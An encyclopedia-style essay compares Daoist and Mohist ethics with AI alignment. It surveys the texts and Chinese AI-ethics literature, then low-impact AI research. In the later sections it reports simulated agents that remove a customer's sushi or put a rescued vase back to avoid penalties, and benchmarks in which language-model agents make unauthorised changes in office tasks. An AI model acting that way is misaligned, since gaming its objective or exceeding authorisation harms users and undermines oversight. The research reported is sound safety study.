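# Daoist and Mohist ethics applied to artificial intelligence

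## The two schools, their texts and their vocabulary

Daoism and Mohism are schools of classical Chinese thought that took shape in the Warring States period, when the old Zhou kingdom had broken up into rival states. Both opposed the followers of Confucius, but for different reasons. Daoists distrusted forced action and fixed rules. Mohists wanted people to care for one another impartially, to judge by public standards and to measure a policy by the good it did. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), their ethics bears on how an AI system should behave and who should set its values.

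The word "school" fits the Mohists better than the early Daoists. The Mohists had leaders, members, training and a list of doctrines, all of which the first Daoists lacked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Daoism* entry, historians of the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE) coined the label "Daoist" long after the main texts had begun to circulate, and it is uncertain whether the early writers saw themselves as sharing a project. Claims about what "the Mohists" believed are therefore easier to support than claims about what "the Daoists" believed, although the Mohists' views also changed.

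### Rival teachers and the Confucian position

Historians disagree about when the Warring States period began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* entry gives 479 BCE, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)* gives 403. The period ended in 221 BCE, when Qin completed its conquest of the other states. From the fourth century onward, wars grew larger and more frequent, and more teachers and strategists tried to persuade rulers to adopt their plans for restoring order, so much of what survives from the period is advice to people in power. The Mohists kept a list of which doctrines to urge on which kinds of state, such as frugality for a poor state and opposition to aggression for a warlike one.

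Confucius (traditionally 551–479 BCE) had lived this sort of life before them. According to the traditional biography, he worked as an official for aristocratic families in the state of Lu, then travelled from state to state looking for an incorrupt ruler, and turned to teaching late in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* entry cautions that many of these details come from anecdotes with a moral to convey. The best-known record of his teaching is the *Analects*, a collection of sayings and conversations.

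Ritual (*li*) was at the centre of that teaching. It included sacrifices to ancestors, the burial of parents, the reception of guests and the bow an official made at court. Confucius allowed some details to change, and accepted a silk ceremonial cap instead of the traditional linen one because silk was cheaper. But he kept bowing before he climbed the steps to the ruler's dais, even after others had begun to bow at the top, because climbing first presumed the ruler's permission. On this view, ritual trains character, because people who repeatedly perform respectful acts with the right attitude become respectful. The virtue they are working toward is *ren*, which means care for others in some passages and complete moral excellence elsewhere.

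These duties belong to roles, and duties to family come first. A governor once boasted to Confucius of a man so upright that he had reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that where he came from, fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that uprightness lay in doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* entry uses the story to show how Confucian texts answer a practical problem without stating a general theory. The story leaves open whether the son should also cover up a murder, or repay the owner of the sheep. Later Confucians, especially Mencius (about 372–289 BCE), defended the broader position known as graded love, which holds that care should be stronger for family and weaker as relationships become more distant.

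Mohists objected that a custom can be old, widespread and wrong, so pointing to ritual cannot settle what is right. Daoists objected instead to the deliberate cultivation of virtue. In the *Laozi*, it is a sign that people have already lost their natural goodness, and more of it makes the loss worse.

### The *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi*

The *Laozi*, or *Daodejing*, is a short book of about five thousand Chinese characters in 81 chapters, much of it in rhyme. By tradition, its sole author was Lao Dan, an archivist at the Zhou court and an older contemporary of Confucius, who wrote it at the request of a border official and then vanished to the west. Few scholars outside China accept the whole story today, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi* entry notes, and some think Lao Dan never existed.

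Archaeology has produced more evidence about the *Laozi* than about the man it is named after. In 1993 excavators opened a tomb from around 300 BCE at Guodian, in Hubei province, and found three groups of bamboo slips with about 2,000 characters of text matching the *Laozi*. Two of the groups have different versions of a passage now in chapter 64, so the copyists probably worked from more than one source. Two silk manuscripts found in 1973 in a tomb of 168 BCE at Mawangdui contain all the present chapters but put the second half of the book first. Most likely, several collections of sayings existed in writing from the later fifth century BCE, gradually merged during the fourth and reached a fairly stable form by the middle of the third. Not all scholars accept this history. Liu Xiaogan has argued from the rhyme patterns for a date close to the traditional early one, while William Baxter,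 using a wider range of linguistic evidence, puts the bulk of the text in the early or middle fourth century.

The manuscripts also affect how Daoist ethics can be interpreted. The standard chapter 19 contains a call to discard benevolence and rightness, two leading Confucian virtues. The Guodian version has artificiality and deceit in their place, and some readers have concluded that the attack on the Confucians came later. That conclusion is probably hasty, because in another of the Guodian groups, benevolence and rightness already appear only after the great dao has declined.

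The *Zhuangzi* is longer and much stranger, a collection of parables and arguments whose characters include butchers, fish, a talking skull and a fictional Confucius. Its namesake, Zhuang Zhou, lived in the later fourth century BCE and may have held minor office. Almost everything else about him comes from the book. The editor Guo Xiang (died 312 CE) produced the present text by cutting a 52-chapter collection to 33 chapters, which he arranged as Inner Chapters (1–7), Outer Chapters (8–22) and Miscellaneous Chapters (23–33). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi* entry follows the sinologist A. C. Graham in tracing the later material to roughly four groups: followers of Zhuang Zhou, advocates of self-preservation, "primitivists" who favoured simple village life over social convention, and "syncretists" who tried to combine every point of view into one.

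Most scholars have credited the Inner Chapters to Zhuang Zhou himself. Klein (2011), in *Were there "Inner Chapters" in the Warring States?*, disputes this. The historian Sima Qian, writing around 100 BCE, described and used a *Zhuangzi* in which those seven chapters had no special importance, and earlier quotations do not show that most of them existed. Klein also argues that the usual reasoning is circular, because Guo Xiang kept what fit his idea of Zhuang Zhou's meaning, and readers have since based their idea of Zhuang Zhou on what he kept. The article concedes that this does not prove a late date, but it is enough to make "the *Zhuangzi*, chapter 2" a safer reference than "Zhuang Zhou believed". Authorship matters less when citing a parable, whose point does not depend on who wrote it, than when combining the stories into one man's system.

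### The *Mozi*

Mo Di, the founder of Mohism, was active from the late fifth century BCE, perhaps into the early fourth. He may have been a craftsman, possibly a carpenter, because Mohist writing constantly refers to tools and trades, and in one passage a king refuses to see him because of his low rank. The *Mozi* gathers the writings of his school. It once had 71 chapter-length books, of which 18 are lost. No part of it is presented as Mo Di's own writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Texts and Authorship* supplement sorts the books into five groups.

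| Books | Contents | Approximate date (BCE) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Short essays and anecdotes, including summaries of doctrine | Middle to late 3rd century |
| 8–39 | Core chapters: ten sets of three essays, plus two attacks on the Confucians | From the late 5th century, in several layers |
| 40–45 | Later Mohist texts on logic, language, ethics, geometry, optics, mechanics and economics | First half of the 3rd century |
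| 46–50 | Dialogues between Mo Di and disciples or opponents, with one longer anecdote | Middle to late 4th century |
| 51–71 | Engineering and tactics for defending cities | Uncertain |

The core chapters matter most for ethics. Each of the school's ten doctrines has a set of three essays under the same title, often with whole paragraphs in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Significance and Chronology of the Triads* supplement favors the view that the essays were successively revised. Within a set, the later essays are longer, cite more history and answer objections that the earlier ones had not raised. An old theory holds instead that the Mohists split into three factions after Mo Di's death and that each kept its own version. Graham revised that theory and sorted the factions into purists, compromisers and reactionaries. The surviving essays do fall into three groups by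 their language, but the groups are very unequal in size, so there is no sign that three complete sets of ten ever existed. Revision is the better explanation because it requires no missing texts. It also means that two essays on one doctrine can differ in substance. The earliest essay on impartial care appeals to social order as its basic good, while the other two appeal to benefit.

The Mozi's prose is so plain that it becomes tedious. Burton Watson, who translated part of the book, complained of its "singular monotony of sentence pattern" but granted that its arguments are orderly and lucid.

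### The Chinese terms

*Dao* means a path, and by extension a way of acting or the course of the world as a whole. Every school of the period claimed to teach the right *dao*. In the *Laozi*, it is also the nameless beginning of all things. Commentators have long disagreed over whether it is a real source from which the world came or only something that any account of the world has to presuppose.

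Non-coercive action (*wu wei*) is acting without forcing things toward a preset end. Translators also write "nonaction" or "effortless action", the latter used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Daoist Philosophy*. It differs from doing nothing, since the *Laozi* contains advice on fighting a war as well as condemnations of aggressive war, cruel punishment and heavy taxes.

Naturalness (*ziran*) literally means the "self-so", what a thing is or does without anyone making it so. It does not mean wilderness, since the natural order of the *Laozi* includes the family, even the king, and basic human needs, as distinct from desires that grow when satisfied. A related Daoist term, the mechanical mind (*ji xin*), comes from a story in chapter 12 of the *Zhuangzi* and refers to the calculating state of mind that supposedly results from using contrivances.

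Impartial care (*jian ai*) is the Mohist demand to care for other people, families and states as for one's own. It is directly opposed to graded love. Other English translations include "inclusive care", "impartial concern" and the older "universal love", which suggests more warmth than the Mohists intended.

The Mohists judged whether an action was right by its benefit (*li*). This is a different Chinese word from the *li* that means ritual. By benefit they meant wealth, a large population and social order. In an orderly society, as they understood it, there was no crime, deceit or war, and people helped one another and supported those without family. Mohist ethics is the earliest known example of consequentialism, the philosophical term for theories that judge actions or practices by their results.

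Mohist standards (*fa*) are public models for judging, as a compass is for circles. The idea is broader than a rule, because a definition, a measuring tool or an exemplary person can each serve as a standard if people can compare a case with it and see whether the two match. The Mohists checked a doctrine with three tests: the precedent of the ancient sage kings, what people have seen and heard, and results in practice. The lists vary slightly from essay to essay, and one version includes the will of Heaven.

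In early Chinese thought, Heaven (*tian*, literally "sky") was the highest power. The Mohists saw it as an impartial moral agent that rewarded people who benefited others and punished those who harmed them. They took it as their supreme standard because they thought parents, teachers and rulers were too often bad. Under their political doctrine of conformity upward (*shang tong*), people should adopt the moral judgments of their superiors, level by level, with Heaven at the top. Daoist writers used the word for something closer to nature, with no preference among creatures.

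### How one school ended and the other lived on

Each Mohist group had a grand master (*juzi*). After members had trained, the group might place them in a government or military post. They paid part of their income to the group, which could expel them if they failed in their duties. Some specialised in defending small states against attack, most famously Song. Outsiders found their zeal alarming. In chapter 33 of the *Zhuangzi*, Mohists drive one another on "until there's no flesh left on their calves or hair on their shins". The writer was unsympathetic, and the *Mozi* itself does not directly recommend self-sacrifice on such a scale.

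No school had more influence than Mohism at its height in the fourth and third centuries BCE, but it later disappeared. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the Mohist communities were probably gone before the Qin dynasty began in 221 BCE, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the movement's end to the middle of the Western Han, a century or so later. Graham pointed to the loss of the Mohists' trade, since nobody needed experts in defending small states once a single empire had conquered them. The Stanford account gives more weight to ideas. Rival schools had absorbed the attractive parts of Mohism, unification had made its campaign against war redundant, and its logical works were close to unreadable. Its remaining distinctive doctrine was a strict thrift that condemned music and costly funerals, which had little appeal for anyone with power. The two explanations are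 compatible, and both attribute the school's decline partly to the peace that followed unification.

The *Mozi* was almost lost. An abridged edition from the seventh century CE displaced the full text for nearly a thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Textual History and Philological Issues* recounts that the complete version survived because someone had copied it into the Daoist scriptures, and that scholars recovered it from there and published it whole in 1552.

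Daoism had by then become an organised religion. Kleeman (2008), in *Tianshi dao*, dates its formal start to the movement of the Celestial Masters, whose founder, Zhang Daoling, reported in 142 CE that the divine Laozi had descended to him on a mountain in Sichuan. The movement rejected blood sacrifice to the old gods. Emperors later supported Daoism, and in 733 one ordered every official to keep a copy of the *Daodejing* at home. Daoism is still practised in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese communities across Southeast Asia. Daoists themselves took the lineage and the teaching to be one thing, though Western writers often separate the religion from a purer "philosophical" Daoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Daoism* entry observes that premodern Chinese had no words for either "philosophy" or "religion".

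### Terms from artificial intelligence

A junk-mail filter illustrates the modern vocabulary. Its *objective* is the quantity that developers train or tell it to increase, such as the share of junk messages it catches. A filter with only that objective could reach a perfect score by blocking all mail. *Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims and respect the limits its makers or users intend. A *specification* is an explicit statement of how the system should behave, for example that it must never block a message from someone in the user's address book. *Low-impact AI* is a system designed to do its task while changing as little else as possible. Such a filter might move suspect messages to a folder and delete nothing.

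Developers can produce such behaviour in two ways. They can write the rules by hand, such as one that blocks any message containing certain words, and anyone can then look up why a message was blocked. Or they can use *training*. They start with a model, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output, and collect many messages that people have already sorted. A training program runs a message through the model, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to make a better answer more likely next time. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. The finished filter may work far better than any list of words, but nobody wrote its rules, and they can't simply be read from the numbers. Today's leading AI systems depend on this general kind of training. Their developers may also write a specification, but they then have to train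 the system to follow it, and the trained system may not fully do so.

A Mohist standard is a tool for comparing a case with a model, so a written specification, a set of sorted examples and a numerical score would each qualify as one. This parallel is an inference from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of standards, which concerns ancient China, not AI.

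## What has been published on these schools and AI

Most writing on classical Chinese thought and AI is Confucian. Daoism has a small literature, much of it short papers and essays, and Mohism appears to have far less. The size of the gap is uncertain because neither of the two relevant surveys sorted the literature by school.

### How much there is

The more recent figure is from Di Toro (2026), *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, an introduction to Chinese AI ethics for Western readers. Di Toro searched CNKI, the main academic database in China, for the Chinese term for "AI ethics" and found 151 articles indexed between January and June 2025. The total includes articles whether or not they draw on ancient philosophy, and the search would miss a paper on the *Mozi* and robots that never used the term.

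The Japanese research note *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("The current state of AI ethics research in China", Hou 2022) gives a better idea of the balance between schools. It reviews work from July 2017 to January 2021, mostly from CNKI and online news. Of the nine works it discusses that apply Chinese thought to AI, eight take up Confucian questions and none is Mohist. The ninth, by Zhu Cheng, starts from the "oneness of all things", an idea that Hou traces to both the *Zhuangzi* and a Confucian classic. Hou chose notable topics and did not aim for completeness, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

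Confucianism's lead in publications is partly due to institutions. Three of the nine works came out of a single debating event in winter 2018 on whether the Confucian distinction between humans and beasts applies to robots. Di Toro also finds Confucian echoes, such as "harmony" and "self-reflection", in the ethical norms for AI that a Chinese government committee issued in 2021.

Di Toro organises the philosophy around the "three doctrines" of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. This traditional grouping never included Mohism, because Mohism had disappeared as a movement by the time Buddhism reached China. The omission matters where Di Toro cites the historian Joseph Needham for the view that only a few ancient schools, such as the Daoists, developed scientific thought, but does not mention the Mohists, who wrote on optics and mechanics. Wang (2026), in *The Engineering Philosophy and Culture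 within Mohist Thought*, quotes Needham's praise of the Mohists for their trust in human reason.

Two surveys include no Mohist work on AI, but neither looked for it, so they are only weak evidence that such work is scarce. Wang's reference list adds a little evidence. It includes seven Chinese works on the *Mozi*, on subjects such as design, education and craftsmanship, but none has AI in its title. Wang was arguing for a Mohist approach to algorithms and had every reason to cite a predecessor. Such work is therefore probably scarce, but a CNKI search for "Mozi" or "Mohist" together with "artificial intelligence" would be a much better test.

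### Chapters, essays and papers

The best-known book is *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a collection edited by Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center. It includes chapters by the philosophers Chenyang Li and Robin Wang. In a separate essay, *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song tried to explain why some Chinese philosophers were less alarmed about AI than Western ones. In Song's account, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put human beings at the top of the universe, treat change as normal, and direct attention to improving oneself. Daoist religion also has many immortals, so a superhuman AI might be just one more kind of being.

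The explanation is plausible but untested. Song offers no survey of opinion and concedes that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. If so, the old texts alone cannot explain the calm. Song also reports that Confucian scholars seemed the most worried, because robots in family life and elder care threaten the relationships their ethics depends on.

Kim's essay *Technodao and the Moral Grammar of AI* mixes Daoist ideas with Confucian virtues and Christian humility. Its most practical suggestion is to treat code reviews and safety audits as modern rituals, which draws more on Confucius than on the *Laozi*. *Guiding Artificial Intelligence Ethics through Laozi's Philosophy* (Cui, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a seven-page conference paper, applies balance, non-action and harmony to biased algorithms, privacy, social fairness and the rivalry between the United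 States and China. Paul D'Ambrosio has brought the *Zhuangzi* into the discussion of moral rules, and Daoism also appears in research on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

Xie (2026), in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, considers AI in education and prefers Daoism to Confucianism outright, arguing that Confucian learning served government and hierarchy. Xie's ideal student is the *zhenren*, or "true person", who uses AI as an aid but does the thinking. More contentiously, Xie argues that when even developers cannot fully explain how an AI system works, people should acknowledge the limits of understanding instead of forcing everything to be transparent. This departs from mainstream AI ethics, including a 2019 Chinese report, described by Di Toro, that made explainability central. But the argument rests on a loose analogy. The *dao* in the *Laozi* is beyond words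 because it comes before all distinctions, whereas an AI system is opaque because nobody has yet worked out what its numbers do, which researchers can investigate.

Most of this work lacks a proposal definite enough for others to attack, but the Confucian literature has one. JeeLoo Liu's "Confucian Robotic Ethics", published in English in 2017 and in Chinese a year later, derived three ranked rules for robots from the virtues of loyalty, reciprocity and humaneness. Loyalty, meaning faithfulness to an assigned role, came first, so a self-driving car should not sacrifice its passengers by hitting a tree, even to save a school bus. Hou summarises two replies. Wu Tongli objected that a car might reasonably put a child on the road before its own driver, and that Liu had turned virtues that depend on context into a rulebook. Fang Xudong argued that a robot which put its role first could become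 morally indifferent, whereas Mencius had held that anyone who saw a baby about to fall into a well would feel moved to help.

### Four principles from the *Zhuangzi*

*物物而不物於物* (Lu 2025) is a good example of the journal articles that apply Daoism to AI. Its title, a phrase from chapter 20 of the *Zhuangzi*, means roughly "treating things as things without becoming a thing to them". Lu, a doctoral student at Sichuan University, argues that AI threatens human agency in three ways: algorithms determine what people regard as important, data displace bodily experience, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for decisions. Lu considers earlier studies too philosophical to be of practical use, so the article offers four principles with applications.

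The table pairs them with two 2019 documents that Hou describes: governance principles from a Chinese government committee and a declaration by young scientists in Shanghai. The pairing is an inference, since Lu cites neither document.

| Principle | What Lu proposes | Nearest item in the 2019 documents |
|---|---|---|
| The *dao* follows naturalness | Green AI and energy-saving algorithms | Environmentally friendly systems |
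| Governing by non-action | AI systems that monitor themselves, estimate risks and correct their own behaviour | Security and control |
| The equality of things | Audits of algorithms, fairness methods and wide access | Fairness; inclusion and sharing |
| The use of the useless | AI in the arts, mental health and education | Benefit to human well-being |

Saving energy and auditing for bias are sensible aims, but they don't depend on the *Zhuangzi*. Its idea of the use of the useless might have led to a more unusual proposal. In the *Zhuangzi*, a gnarled tree lives to a great age because carpenters can do nothing with it. Finding work for AI in the arts is closer to the carpenters' view, which values things for their usefulness.

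Non-action is the principle most likely to conflict with ordinary AI ethics. Lu wants self-correcting systems to keep producing acceptable results without real-time human supervision, but the Chinese official documents in Di Toro's survey require human control and hold people ultimately responsible. Lu does not explain how anyone would know whether the self-correction was working, or why constant self-monitoring should count as non-action.

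### A Mohist counterpart

Wang, a doctoral candidate in engineering education at Zhejiang University, writes mainly about teaching engineers and discusses AI only briefly. Wang interprets impartial care as fairness in data, the condemnation of aggression as cybersecurity, and frugality as green computing. Wang also applies the Mohist wish that the strong should not oppress the weak to computing power, which would be shared out so that large firms cannot monopolise it. The most promising suggestion is that reviewers of algorithms use the three tests, because these were already a procedure for checking claims, though the paper does not try them on an algorithm.

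Other parallels are strained. The Mohists urged people to believe in ghosts who punish wrongdoing, and Wang turns this into a tamper-proof record of an AI system's decisions, for use after accidents with self-driving cars. A record may help identify the culprit, but the ghosts were also supposed to carry out the punishment. Wang then compares conformity upward with blockchain, a technology that lets many computers keep a shared record without a central authority. Wang acknowledges that the two look like opposites but replies that both aim at order and consensus. Almost every form of government has these aims, so sharing them is weak evidence of a parallel.

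Lu and Wang give much the same advice on energy and fairness, though they draw on schools that disagreed about nearly everything. This suggests that they chose the advice first and found classical support for it afterwards. Examining where the schools disagree would be more useful. For example, the Mohists condemned music as a waste of resources, so a strict Mohist would object to Lu's proposal to use AI in the arts. Neither author considers such a case.

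### Datasets and tests

Chinese values also appear in technical research on language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to make a model express several values at once without retraining it. Their method tries different versions of a written instruction, scores the model's answers for each value, and keeps the version that works best. They tested it on five sets of values, none of them Daoist or Mohist. Three concerned helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other two represented "modern liberalism" and "Confucianism".

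Even the Confucian set is only an approximation. Jiang and colleagues matched five traditional virtues to four of the ten general human values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. They matched rightness to conformity, although their paper describes rightness as more than following rules. Conformity also fits Confucius poorly, since he refused to follow the new fashion in bowing at court.

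A set of Mohist values built from the same list would cut across the paper's categories. Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for people one often meets, which suits graded love, and places concern for everyone under universalism, which Jiang and colleagues assigned to liberalism. A Mohist set would need universalism for impartial care and conformity for obedience to superiors. Daoism would be even harder to fit, because non-coercive action is a way of acting rather than a goal. These are inferences from the definitions and were not tested in the paper.

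*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger resource, a collection of 257,609 short rules of conduct sorted under China's core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, harmony, patriotism and integrity. None of the twelve is named after a classical school, but the content can overlap. Under harmony, for instance, the collection has rules against war between states and against rulers who harm their people, both concerns that Mohists would have recognised.

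Wu and colleagues also compared training from concrete rules with training from value names alone. They had one model write 5,000 user questions from value names and 5,000 more from the names together with specific rules. The same model answered the questions, and the researchers trained two smaller models on the results. Both smaller models scored higher on a Chinese test of moral judgement when trained on the questions based on rules, one by 2.97 percentage points and the other by 12.82. "Naturalness" and "impartial care" are closer to value names than to rules, so anyone who wanted to train a model on them would probably do better to write out specific cases first, although this fits awkwardly with Daoism's distrust of fixed rules.

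In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral attitudes to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made only a slight difference. The models, which include GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. The surveys measured general concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, so the results cannot show whether a model leans toward any ancient school. On one of the surveys, the Chinese participants were on average slightly more like the Americans than like one another, so "Chinese values" is too broad a label to stand in for any of these schools.

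### Risks of method

Song and Lu both use a line from chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi* about heaven and earth being born together with us. Song paraphrases it to help explain why Chinese philosophers are relaxed about AI, while Lu quotes it before warning that AI may enslave its makers. Neither conclusion follows from the line alone, and Song and Lu rely on different passages to support theirs.

Lu also treats the *Zhuangzi* as the work of one author. Chapter 10 attacks clever craftsmen and moralists, including Mo Di, for confusing the world, while chapter 3 praises a cook whose skill with a knife goes beyond technique. Lu reconciles the two by arguing that technique is harmful when cut off from the *dao* and good when guided by it. But Graham attributed chapter 10 to the "primitivists", not to the author of the cook's story. If he was right, the two passages may disagree. The article's first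 principle is from the *Laozi*, not the *Zhuangzi*. Di Toro and Xie both cite the phrase from chapter 25.

Mohism is more at risk of being read anachronistically, because its tools and tests can look modern. Wang credits the Mohists with the world's earliest view of systems engineering, partly because they distinguished parts from wholes. They did draw that distinction, but it falls far short of a method for designing complex machines. Xie is more cautious, and warns that the paper's own approach risks romanticising Daoism and misreading it through Western categories.

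Specialists can disagree about what Daoism implies for AI. In passages that Di Toro quotes, Chenyang Li suggests that Daoists could readily accept that humans are not special, and that our future may lie in merging with AI, while Robin Wang doubts that a machine could ever flow with the *dao*. Both positions have some basis in Daoist texts, so anyone who claims that Daoism welcomes or rejects AI needs to argue for preferring one of them.

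## Non-coercive action and low-impact AI

Lu interpreted non-action as a call for AI systems that correct themselves. The *Laozi* contains a more definite idea that is closer to low-impact AI. This comparison is an inference, because computer scientists developed low-impact methods to handle badly specified objectives and did not derive them from Daoism.

### Non-coercive action in the *Laozi*

Four chapters of the *Daodejing* give the main outline of non-coercive action. In chapter 2, the sage acts without forcing, teaches without words and claims no credit for the results. Chapter 37 attributes the same conduct to the *dao*, which "never acts yet nothing is left undone", and says that all creatures would transform on their own if rulers kept to it. Chapter 48 contrasts study, in which people gain something every day, with following the *dao*, in which they give something up every day until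 they no longer force anything. The reason given in chapter 64 is that people who force things ruin them, so the sage helps things develop naturally and does not dare to do more.

Interpreters disagree about what the sage gives up. Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026) collect several answers in *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*. Edward Slingerland calls non-coercive action "effortless" and "non-purposive". Liu lists three characteristics of it: leaving things alone when they are going well, acting without selfish desire when action is necessary, and always following the *dao* instead of imposing artificial control.

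The answers differ in whether they concern how someone acts, why they act, or what they do to others. A practised burglar can open a lock without effort or hesitation, so effortlessness does not rule out interference. Officials who move villagers into modern flats for the villagers' own good may have no selfish desire, but they have a preset end and interfere a great deal. For an AI system, non-interference is the easiest reading to apply, because an observer can check it without knowing what, if anything, the system experiences. Effortlessness is harder to apply, since nobody knows what effort would be for a piece of software.

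Chapter 64 also advises dealing with trouble while it is still small, so non-coercive action cannot mean idleness. It does not mean obedience either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Daoist norms to navigation, in which there are natural openings to follow but no commands. An AI system that felled a forest on request would be both obedient and coercive. Non-coercive action is closer to caution, but a merely cautious person holds back for fear of a mistake and would go ahead once sure of the outcome. The sage of chapter 2 also gives up ownership and credit, and would have no reason to take them back even if sure of the outcome.

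### Putting a price on change

Research on low-impact AI starts from a practical difficulty: designers cannot list everything that a system ought to leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples. A robot that takes the shortest path across a room will break a vase, which it could avoid with a small detour. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but also forbid the omelette, so the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

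score = task reward − λ × change to the world

The number λ (lambda) sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of impact. In an example with invented numbers, someone asks an AI agent, a system that can carry out actions on a computer, to free up space on a shared drive. Plan A deletes every old file, including other people's, for a reward of 10 and an impact of 6. Plan B deletes only temporary files, for a reward of 7 and an impact of 1. Doing nothing has no reward and no impact.

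| λ | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Score of doing nothing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | Plan A |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 0 | Plan A |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Plan B |
| 8 | −38 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The agent switches from plan A to plan B once λ passes 0.6, where both plans score 6.4. Once λ exceeds 7, plan B scores below zero, so the agent does nothing. Plan B is no more harmful than before, but the higher λ increases its penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove that in a broad class of such systems a high enough λ always leads to the default action. They propose raising λ after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones.

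Penalties can produce inaction during training too. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines models that lose points for wrong answers but may decline to answer. In one simulation, the best strategy was to answer 46.9% of the questions, and training with the penalty lost all of that strategy's benefit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a more general trade-off, in which constraining an AI system reduces the risk from a badly specified objective but also limits the good the system can do.

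### Change compared with what?

Before designers can measure change, they need a baseline, the state of the world that counts as unchanged. An obvious choice is the state when the system started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square, but it incurs a penalty if the starting state can no longer be restored. Nobody can restore that state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, even though the penalty was meant to prevent interference.

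The designers can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer then gets the sushi, but the comparison causes a problem in another test, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A similar agent that treated patients could have an incentive to cure someone and then undo the cure.

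A stepwise baseline removes this incentive. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent incurs one penalty for a rescue and gains nothing by reversing it. The designers also have to project each action's effects forward. Otherwise an agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty, because the vase would still be intact at the moment of comparison.

They also have to decide how to measure the size of a change. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach and averages the losses. Alexander Turner and others introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which measures how much the agent's ability to achieve each of a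 set of other goals has changed, up or down. In small simulated worlds, both measures avoided the problems with the sushi and the vases when used with the stepwise baseline.

Both methods date from 2018 to 2020 and now matter mainly because later work built on them. Overman and Bayati point out that attainable utility preservation required calculating in full how well the agent could achieve each extra goal, and offered no principled way to choose λ. Doing nothing is also not always a safe default. A self-driving car at motorway speed will crash if its software does nothing, so a sensible default there would be to slow down and stop. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal, made by Kosoy in 2021, to judge a system's performance against the result expected from an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

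### Side effects in current AI agents

Unwanted side effects are now a common problem when AI models use office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task listed the changes the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8%. In one of these, a user asks the model to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject, so the model should ask which one. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for similar cases in programming, where an agent finishes the job but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls.

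When the researchers told three models to seek confirmation, unauthorised changes fell by 52–71%, but restraint again reduced performance, with task success falling by 13 to 17 percentage points. The test avoids the puzzles about baselines because it compares the agent's actions with a list of permissions instead of an imagined world without the agent, but someone has to write that list for every task. The test also measures authorisation rather than harm, which makes it closer to obedience than to anything in the *Laozi*. A harmless extra favour counts as a violation, while a damaging change that the user asked for does not.

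Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks low impact above the task instead of trading one against the other. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five scores, in descending order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher score. If the agent on the shared drive simply ranked impact above its task, it would reject both plans, since doing nothing changes less than either. Nayebi's agent avoids this paralysis because its highest score rewards waiting for a human to approve or stop an action, and penalises switching itself off.

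### A low-impact agent still maximises

The *Laozi* and low-impact AI both give weight to what would happen without the agent, which is close to the Daoist idea of naturalness. Both also value open possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the *dao* as a structure of possible paths, and relative reachability measures how many states of the world an agent has closed off. But relative reachability is based on what the agent itself can reach, so it could show no change when an action takes options away from a person and leaves the agent's own intact. The *Laozi* is concerned with other creatures, which should develop by themselves.

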